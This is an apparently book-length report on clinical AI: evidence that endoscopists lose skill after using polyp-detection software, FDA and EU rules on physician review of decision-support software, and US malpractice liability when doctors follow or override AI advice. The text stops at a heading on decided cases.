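The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software came on automatically on some days and was off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared the endoscopists' unaided work in roughly the three months before and after the software arrived.

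| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies, so the endoscopists may have missed mainly lower-risk growths. Advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion, however.

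The last row of the table does not easily fit a simple account of deskilling, in which the software weakened only unaided work. If that were the whole effect, endoscopists should have done at least as well with the software as they had before it was introduced. They did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they searched less carefully whether or not they had the software, and it made up only part of the loss. Or something unrelated to AI, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without the software.

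Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they think casts doubt on earlier trials. A trial comparing only the conditions in the last two rows would appear to show that the software improved detection by about three points, even though detection was higher before anyone used it.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested a different cause. He noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for diagnostic patients on their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

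The suspension raises a problem of case mix, because patients from a waiting list may have differed from earlier patients in ways other than age and sex. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 37% of patients.

The fall was also uneven, and was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an ordinary result to follow an unusually good one. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and anything else that changed for them that winter could have had a large effect on the result.

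Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. But they could easily change a habit in that time. The Polish team told The Hospitalist that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior", and suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. If this is the explanation, the doctors were still able to find the adenomas but were looking less carefully. Doctors can probably recover attention more easily than skill, but their attention can also lapse much sooner.

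### Later studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after AI is removed. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

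| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more could also hide a decline, since a less careful search would probably miss small polyps first. The experienced endoscopists found no more with the software than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and had no chance to become dependent on it.

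Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from Poland to timing. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might search less carefully when they expect to have the software back soon, and this effect might disappear once the software is gone for good.

A Japanese study does not fit this explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had installed the software in half its examination rooms. The 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) also worked with and without AI during the same period, yet their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. But doctors often improve over three years anyway,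 and the study had no group that never used AI, so it could have missed a small loss.

Sánchez treats findings like the Polish one as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right. The evidence that experienced doctors lose their skill is weak, and the more likely danger is that they become less careful while AI is helping them. But all three studies cover one visual task in which the doctor still performs the whole examination. A system that proposes a diagnosis takes over more of the thinking and may affect skill differently.

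### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

AI helps many beginners while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that the software increased detection. But AAMC describes a Danish study in which experienced endoscopists benefited and inexperienced ones did not. The meta-analysis identifies how well trainees perform unaided after learning with the software as the priority question for research.

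Good results with AI can hide a missing skill. A supervisor who sees that a trainee using it has a high detection rate cannot tell how many of the polyps the trainee would have found alone. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that the gap in skill might appear only when someone removes the software.

The last phase of the Norwegian trial comes closest to a test, but three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in it. All seven had also done at least 100 before the trial, so they had already learned the basics without AI.

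Ong and colleagues compare two studies of diagnostic reasoning in medical students that seem to disagree. In one, an experiment by Teng and colleagues, students who saw misleading explanations were less accurate than those who had no AI, and correct explanations did not help. AI also made the students more confident, and those who saw misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. This could be dangerous on a ward, where doubt prompts junior doctors to ask for help.

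In the other study, Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior students over 12 months of hospital placements, where they used AI with experienced clinicians supervising them. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported a better understanding of it, and those who reported a better understanding also tended to score higher for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues think supervision and actively working through cases may explain the difference. But the students rated themselves, and keener students may have used the AI more.

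Neither study measured what the students could later do alone. Teng's students answered with the explanations in front of them, so the experiment shows that wrong advice misled them but not whether it stopped them learning. To test for never skilling, a medical school could randomly assign students to learn with or without AI for several months, then test everyone on new cases without it. A second set of cases, accompanied by AI advice that was sometimes wrong, would show which group was better at checking.

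In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study in Germany, trainee general practitioners worried that heavy use of AI would leave them fewer chances to learn to reason independently, even though they commonly formed their own hypothesis before asking AI to challenge it.

### Measures to preserve skill

In October 2026, Diaz reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Staff at The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York must be able to do a task without AI before they may use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Banner Health examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, as Dyrda (2026) describes in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

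Medical schools are trying similar things. According to AAMC, a professor at the University of Georgia wants students to think for themselves before using AI, and one at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. Wachter points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months, and suggests that AI tools could periodically test or coach the doctors who use them.

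Nobody appears to have compared clinicians who followed any of these measures with clinicians who did not. Judging by the colonoscopy studies, Brooklyn's rule should help prevent never skilling, but it would not have protected the Polish endoscopists, who could all do the task well before the software arrived.

Regular unaided practice may not be enough to preserve the skill either. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, so if AI caused their fall in detection, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also kept working without AI part of the time, and their detection did not fall, so the value of unaided practice remains uncertain.

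Periodic testing would at least reveal a problem, but one doctor's everyday results would be too few to rely on. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. A test using recorded examinations, many with known polyps, would give an answer much sooner. However, doctors try hard in a test, and one who passes easily may still search carelessly in routine work, so the hospital would also need to pool everyday results across the department.

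### When skill fades and the system improves

As reviewers become less skilled, review is worthwhile only at higher error rates. In the earlier example, where reviewers caught half of all errors, review was worthwhile whenever more than about 1.4% of outputs were wrong. If they caught only a quarter of errors and nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to 2.7%. A hospital whose system is wrong 2% of the time would then have reason to drop review simply because its reviewers had become worse, and dropping it would further reduce their practice. The case for review would be weaker still if the system improved at the same time.

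Patients could still benefit from AI overall, even if doctors become worse at working without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports a national study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. The lower rate supports this view if the software caused much of the drop, but other improvements in care may explain part of it.

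Suppose doctors missed 10% of abnormalities before they had an AI system, miss 5% with it, and would now miss 16% without it. If the system is unavailable 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year, the average miss rate is 5.1%, about half what it was originally. But patients who come in on those days face more than three times the usual risk of a missed abnormality, and a higher risk than before the hospital bought the system.

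During an outage, a department may be short of staff as well as skill. AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% in the Swedish mammography trial. If a department reduced its staff to match, each radiologist would have about 1.8 times the usual number of readings when the software failed. The department could postpone screening for a few days, but an intensive care unit cannot delay its patients' care.

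A hospital may also turn a system off because it has become unreliable. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that hospitals now design a tool's off switch before they launch it. If staff can no longer manage without the tool, managers will hesitate to press the switch. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the summit that Tanner reported on, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

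HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers, compares a backup plan to the generators that every US hospital keeps for power cuts. Hospitals could also copy their generator tests by turning the AI off for a planned shift with extra staff on duty. They would learn how much longer the work takes without it, and a second reader could count what the first one missed.

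## What regulators require of physician review

The law partly determines whether staff can check an AI tool while it is running, though hospitals can decide whether to test how staff manage without it. In the US, a program may be exempt from regulation if a professional can review the basis of its recommendations. In the EU, regulated programs must have human oversight, among other requirements.

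### Four conditions for escaping the device rules

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA has authority only over software that meets the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the law. To escape the definition, software must meet all four of these conditions:

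1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives recommendations about them.
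4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two conditions concern data. A single potassium result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern because the sensor takes them repeatedly. FDA also treats a DNA sequence as a pattern, so software that ranks the variants in a child's exome fails the first condition. The boundary is unclear, since FDA counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern in one example but does not raise that objection to daily readings in another.

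Under the third condition, software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. For example, it may offer a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. Developers should also list its inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or corrupted data. Pointing out missing data would have helped at Mass General Brigham, where the Epic sepsis model treated a blank oxygen field as room air. Developers may meet the condition in other ways, and FDA says some may need to test whether professionals can use the information.

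This condition relies on physicians to do the checking that FDA would otherwise do. When a developer applies for clearance, FDA reviews evidence of how the product performs. It reviews no evidence for exempt software, on the theory that a physician can judge each recommendation. The condition concerns what the developer intends, so a program can meet it even if no physician ever opens the explanation.

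### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding. FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

The main practical change is that FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA has not changed its reading of the law. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. A program may now, for example, suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

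The old preference for lists may not have protected anyone, because radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a list.

FDA also changed which condition it applies to software for time-critical decisions. In 2022 it held that such software failed the third condition, and critics objected that the law does not mention urgency in that condition. FDA now applies the fourth condition instead, because a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington notes that FDA's overall approach to such software stays the same.

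If the new objection is lack of time, a developer could try to show that professionals can check its product in the seconds they have. FDA's current wording leaves little room for this argument, since it rules out all software for critical, time-sensitive decisions.

FDA did not define "time-critical", and its examples cover only the extremes. It does not intend to enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from a few standard facts, or software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. It does intend to enforce them if the heart attack and stroke software predicts risk for the next 24 hours, or if software uses near-real-time measurements to estimate the risk of death in hospital and guide immediate care. A developer whose score predicts readmission within a week cannot tell from these examples whether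 FDA would enforce the rules. FDA did not define "clinically appropriate" either, so developers have to guess when a single recommendation is acceptable.

In its guidance, FDA lists AI among the methods a developer should summarise for users, so Covington slightly overstates the gap when it describes the guidance as silent on AI. But FDA does not explain how a physician could review the basis of a neural network's recommendation.

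### Three systems under the test

The table shows how the four conditions apply to a drug-interaction list, a sepsis score calculated from streaming data, and a language model that summarises a chart.

| Condition | Drug-interaction list | Sepsis score | Chart summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Not met | Met if it reads only text and single results |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Not met | Met |
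| 3. Informs without directing | Met | Not met | Met if it only summarises |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met if it cites its source | Not met | Uncertain |
| Is it a medical device? | No | Yes | Probably not |

FDA gives the drug-interaction list as an example of exempt software. It is easy to check because the doctor sees the two drugs and can look up the warning on the label.

FDA's guidance also classifies the sepsis score as a device, because software that detects sepsis from a patient's information and raises an alarm gives a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision. Using streaming data is a further reason for this classification, since repeated readings count as a pattern. Toro-Tobon and colleagues nevertheless describe hospital risk scores as unregulated.

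By the same reasoning, an automatic alarm based on NEWS would probably be a device too, even though a nurse can check the calculation by hand. Under FDA's reading, whether urgent software meets the fourth condition depends on how much time the professional has, however simple the method is.

Chart summaries are the hardest to classify. FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can be exempt. A summary's basis is the chart, so a physician can check any sentence against it. But to find what the summary omits, she would have to read the whole chart, which would take almost four hours for the median emergency patient in Wisconsin.

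Whether a model is exempt can also depend on its use. A model that drafts routine discharge papers may be exempt. If it also interprets a heart tracing, it fails the first condition. If the developer intends it for deciding whether to treat a stroke immediately, it fails the fourth. Covington finds it unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools.

A regulator is supposed to review the sepsis score, which doctors can hardly check. The summary probably doesn't need that review, even though doctors in the paediatric discharge trial also missed many errors in such text.

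### A risk grid for generative AI

FDA addressed language models in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions. On its page for the paper, FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

FDA has cleared almost no generative AI. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices in June and found none that appeared to use it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, UpDoc, cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers get clearance, describes UpDoc as a language model that handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. Yet most US hospitals in the 2025 survey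 already used generative AI. When such a tool affects care, clinicians usually have to make checks that no regulator has made.

The discussion paper would place each software function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels. At the first level, the software only gives information, as a cardiovascular risk score does. At the second, it directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to go to an emergency department. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone.

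The other axis measures how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. For software that acts autonomously, MedTech Dive reports that prescribing antibiotics for strep throat may carry a different risk from starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics, FDA's view is that telling patients to talk to their doctor does not make such advice less directive.

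Lenz compares the grid with the standard method of assessing device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. More autonomous software receives less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to do harm.

This works only if the supervisor catches errors. Suppose software proposes 20 harmful actions. Without supervision, all 20 go ahead. If the supervisors do as well as the intensive-care doctors who stopped or referred 92% of unsafe doses, about two go ahead. If they do as badly as the junior clinicians who found 15.8% of a language model's hallucinations, about 17 go ahead. The product would then be nearly as dangerous as an autonomous one, but the grid would still place it a level lower. The two studies tested very different tasks, so neither figure predicts how a given product would fare.

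FDA is considering tests that could reveal this. Innolitics reports that the paper lists ten things to measure in the laboratory and mentions automation bias under one of them. Another of the ten, for software that carries out tasks, is whether the software stops for a human to check before it does something irreversible.

After that, a developer would confirm the results in one of five more realistic ways. It could run the software on past patients' data, run it silently in a hospital, test it with actors, have clinicians judge its output, or conduct a prospective study. The first two cannot show whether a supervisor would notice a mistake, because no treating clinician sees the output. FDA could therefore credit a product for supervision that nobody had tested, unless it required a study with clinicians who act on the output.

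The paper also raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" if developers monitor their products more closely after launch. Innolitics, which sells help with such work, strongly favours this because a study before launch covers only one version of a model, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested the same trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. If FDA accepted it, less would be known about the products physicians supervise, and more would depend on their review in the first months.

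Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not explained which generative functions are devices, what evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. Formal rules may take years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

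### What the comments asked for

FDA received more than 500 comments by the end of October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice in them varied widely. Some provider groups want FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports both axes but asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a product on them, because two developers could otherwise describe similar products differently. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and hospitals, also opposes using the grid as a new classification system because it fears that sharp boundaries would lead developers to design around the boundary rather than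 the risk.

The Chamber also wants FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output before it affects care, and how well qualified that person is. This is reasonable in principle because review can prevent harm, but qualifications are a poor substitute for measured performance. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If a developer wants FDA to count human review in its favor, FDA could ask it to show how many of the product's errors similarly qualified reviewers catch.

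The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In its June policies, the AMA demands transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants tools to cite their evidence and explain their output so that physicians can evaluate them.

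The AMA and the Chamber both rely on the physician, the AMA because it wants physicians to keep control of care, and the Chamber because it wants the FDA to count their presence when it assesses a product's risk. The consumer group Public Citizen had asked for stricter treatment at an FDA committee meeting in 2024. According to the FDA's minutes, it said some generative AI devices should be presumed high-risk, the class that needs the most evidence before sale.

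A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance. Until that guidance appears, the January guidance remains FDA's main statement on when a physician's review can exempt decision-support software from medical device regulation.

### European and British rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Such software must therefore meet the Article 14 requirement even if a physician can check its output.

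Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what meaningful review needs, but neither article mentions time, though a court could read it into "support".

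The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that they resist it. Training in AI did not reliably protect the physicians in Qazi's first trial from it.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed revising device law so that Article 14 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, leaving the Commission to add similar requirements to the device rules later. The Act may have changed since these proposals, so either date is worth checking against its current text.

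The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies the general device regulations of 2002 to AI software, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. Some tasks have their own requirements. Nash and colleagues noted, for example, that a human must currently sign the report on a chest X-ray. At a conference in Boston, British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

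### Whether a basis on paper allows review on a ward

One of FDA's examples illustrates the difference between enabling physicians to review the basis for a recommendation and physicians actually reviewing it. In the example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but FDA considers the software a device because the developer has not fully disclosed its inputs, described its training data in enough detail or shown which factors influenced each recommendation. If the developer published this information, the same software could become exempt without being any more accurate.

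In the second, software ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies. It fails the fourth condition partly because users cannot get the full study reports. Suppose the ranking is based on ten reports of 5,000 words each. At 250 words a minute, a doctor would need more than three hours to read them. A psychiatrist may well know the main studies already and could use that knowledge for every later patient. A family doctor with a short appointment would probably look only at the top of the list.

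FDA's new guidance advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overload. But in its examples of exempt software, FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training". That time depends on staffing, which neither FDA nor the developer controls, and a recommendation that is easy to check in a quiet clinic may go unchecked on a crowded ward. FDA's distinction between urgent and other decisions does not account for this, because a doctor with 20 minutes per patient is short of time even when the decision could wait until tomorrow.

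FDA also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experiment that gave pathologists a ten-second countdown supports this only weakly. The claim is not needed for the simpler argument that someone without time to open the record cannot check it.

Showing physicians the basis for a recommendation may not be enough, even with no time limit. In Jabbour's experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. The fourth condition does seem realistic for a drug-interaction warning, where the basis is one rule and two prescriptions. Requiring clearance for every such warning would cost developers a lot and protect few patients. The condition is much less convincing when the basis is a long chart or a model trained on thousands of patients.

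Classifying more software as devices would leave some problems unsolved. The Congressional Research Service explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Developers can get approval in advance for planned updates, but hospitals' patients and practices also change. Congress has told FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them.

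FDA could make the fourth condition more demanding without changing the law, by recommending that developers measure how well users review recommendations as well as enable them to do so. A developer would give typical users a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, with the explanation it plans to supply and the time they normally have, and report how many of each kind they rejected. With 250 reviews of wrong recommendations, it could estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. It would need more reviews if each user did several, because users differ in skill. The study would still be small compared with a clinical trial.

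## Who is liable when a reviewed recommendation harms a patient

The FDA can decide whether a developer may sell an AI device in the United States, but it cannot order anyone to compensate a patient the device has harmed. The patient usually has to sue under state law, and the outcome can depend heavily on what the physician did with the AI's recommendation.

### Three routes to compensation in the United States

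A patient can sue the clinician for negligence. She has to show that the clinician's conduct fell below the standard of care and more likely than not caused her injury. Other doctors testify about what a competent colleague would have done. An AI recommendation may help a doctor show that a decision was reasonable, but it does not excuse a decision that a competent colleague would have rejected.

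Most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when software only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review. The review adds that the standard of care may rise as tools improve. If an accurate tool becomes normal in a specialty, a doctor who ignores it or never uses it could be negligent.

The patient can also sue the hospital. A hospital may have to pay for a mistake by a doctor it employs, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it installs a model without testing it locally or keeps using one that staff have reported as faulty.

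The remaining option is a product liability claim against the developer, which usually alleges that the product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. Such claims face three obstacles when the product is medical software.

Strict product liability applies only to products, and many courts have treated software as information or a service. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a score used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. A sepsis score is also a calculation that informs someone else's decision, so its developer could cite that case. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. It isn't clear whether a court would treat a wrong diagnosis as a defect in the software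 or as an idea it expressed.

The second obstacle is federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that preemption blocks most injury claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that FDA cleared because it was similar to one already on sale. FDA has cleared most AI devices this way, so preemption should protect few of their developers. Software exempt from device regulation has had no FDA review to support this defence.

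Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns the physician need not also warn the patient, because the physician is supposed to weigh the warning and advise the patient. A developer could defend itself by showing that its manual reported a high rate of false alarms, even if the physician had no time to consider that rate for each alert. The doctrine is not a defense to a claim that the design itself was defective.

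Proving a design defect is hard too. Every diagnostic test produces some errors, so one wrong output does not prove a defect. In many states, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a neural network, that could require access to the training data and experts who can say what the developer should have done differently.

### One thyroid nodule, four outcomes

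In a thyroid example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues in the BMJ, an endocrinologist judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Liability depends on which assessment is correct and what the endocrinologist does.

| | Doctor follows the flag | Doctor overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: cancer | The biopsy finds the cancer, and nobody has a claim over the decision | The diagnosis comes late, and the patient may sue the doctor and hospital |
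| AI is wrong: cyst | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy and may sue the doctor, hospital or developer | The patient avoids the biopsy, and nobody has a claim |

**The AI is right and the doctor follows it.** The patient could still sue over a badly performed biopsy, but that claim would have nothing to do with the AI.

**The AI is right and the doctor overrides it.** The patient's lawyer can show the jury a written warning that the doctor dismissed. The patient still has to prove that a competent endocrinologist would have ordered a biopsy after seeing the same ultrasound and warning. If the hospital employs the doctor, it may have to pay as well. A claim against the developer would be weak because the output was correct, although the patient might argue that the tool raised so many false alarms that doctors had learned to ignore it.

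Causation may be the hardest part, since most thyroid cancers grow slowly. Suppose 2 in 100 such patients die of the cancer after prompt treatment and 3 in 100 die after a delay. The delay accounts for only one of the three deaths, so the family of a patient who died could not show that the delay more likely than not caused the death. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but others do not. A patient who survived could claim for the more extensive surgery that the delay made necessary.

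**The AI is wrong and the doctor follows it.** The endocrinologist had thought the nodule was a cyst, and the patient can ask why he abandoned that opinion. To hold him liable, she has to prove that a competent colleague would have disregarded the flag. She could also sue the hospital if it failed to test the tool or pressed doctors to follow it. A claim against the developer would face the three obstacles above, and the developer would also argue that the doctor was there to catch such errors.

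A needle biopsy usually does little harm, so few lawyers would take the case. The damages would be much larger if an ambiguous biopsy led to surgery that injured the nerve to the patient's voice box.

**The AI is wrong and the doctor overrides it.** The review has worked as intended, but the doctor gets no legal reward. He has spent time documenting his reasons and reassuring the patient, and the hospital may never learn that he prevented an unnecessary procedure.

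The endocrinologist has to choose without knowing which case he is in. Suppose the tool flags 100 nodules that look like cysts to him, and three are cancers. Overriding every flag would give three patients a late diagnosis, while following every flag would give 97 an unnecessary biopsy. If half the patients with late diagnoses sue, but only one in 200 of those with unnecessary biopsies does, he can expect 1.5 lawsuits from overriding and about 0.5 from following. Fear of lawsuits would push him towards ordering all 100 biopsies, whether or not finding three slow-growing cancers sooner was worth 97 needless procedures.

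### How potential jurors judge the doctor

The calculation assumes that juries judge a decision on its merits. Experiments with potential jurors suggest that the AI's opinion also counts.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged the physician's liability.

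When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it, as expected, since rejecting it also meant departing from standard care. When the AI recommended something unusual, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get a similar reduction in risk. Doctors usually think of standard care as legally safe, but contrary advice from an AI seems to make it less safe.

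Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence more simply, as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Their own randomised trial addresses the same question in legal systems where court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability. Experts might give the AI's opinion less weight than jurors would because they can judge the treatment themselves.

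A study in *NEJM AI* by Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested disagreement more directly. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

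| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but more participants sided with the patient when an AI had found the abnormality. Compared with no AI, the share siding with the patient rose by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that also missed the abnormality did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants learned that it rarely missed anything, and even then the effect was clear only for the brain bleed.

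In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points when they knew that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong. In the lung cancer case it fell by only six points, which could be due to chance. A doctor sued for dismissing a sepsis alert would still want the jury to know that, for example, only 14% of such alerts are correct. She can tell them only if her hospital has measured it, so monitoring a model's accuracy may protect staff as well as patients.

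These participants read short summaries, whereas a real jury hears from witnesses and lawyers on both sides, follows a judge's instructions and deliberates. An expert could explain why a competent radiologist would have missed the bleed too. The experiments are better evidence of how jurors initially react than of how often doctors would lose in court.

### The few decided cases

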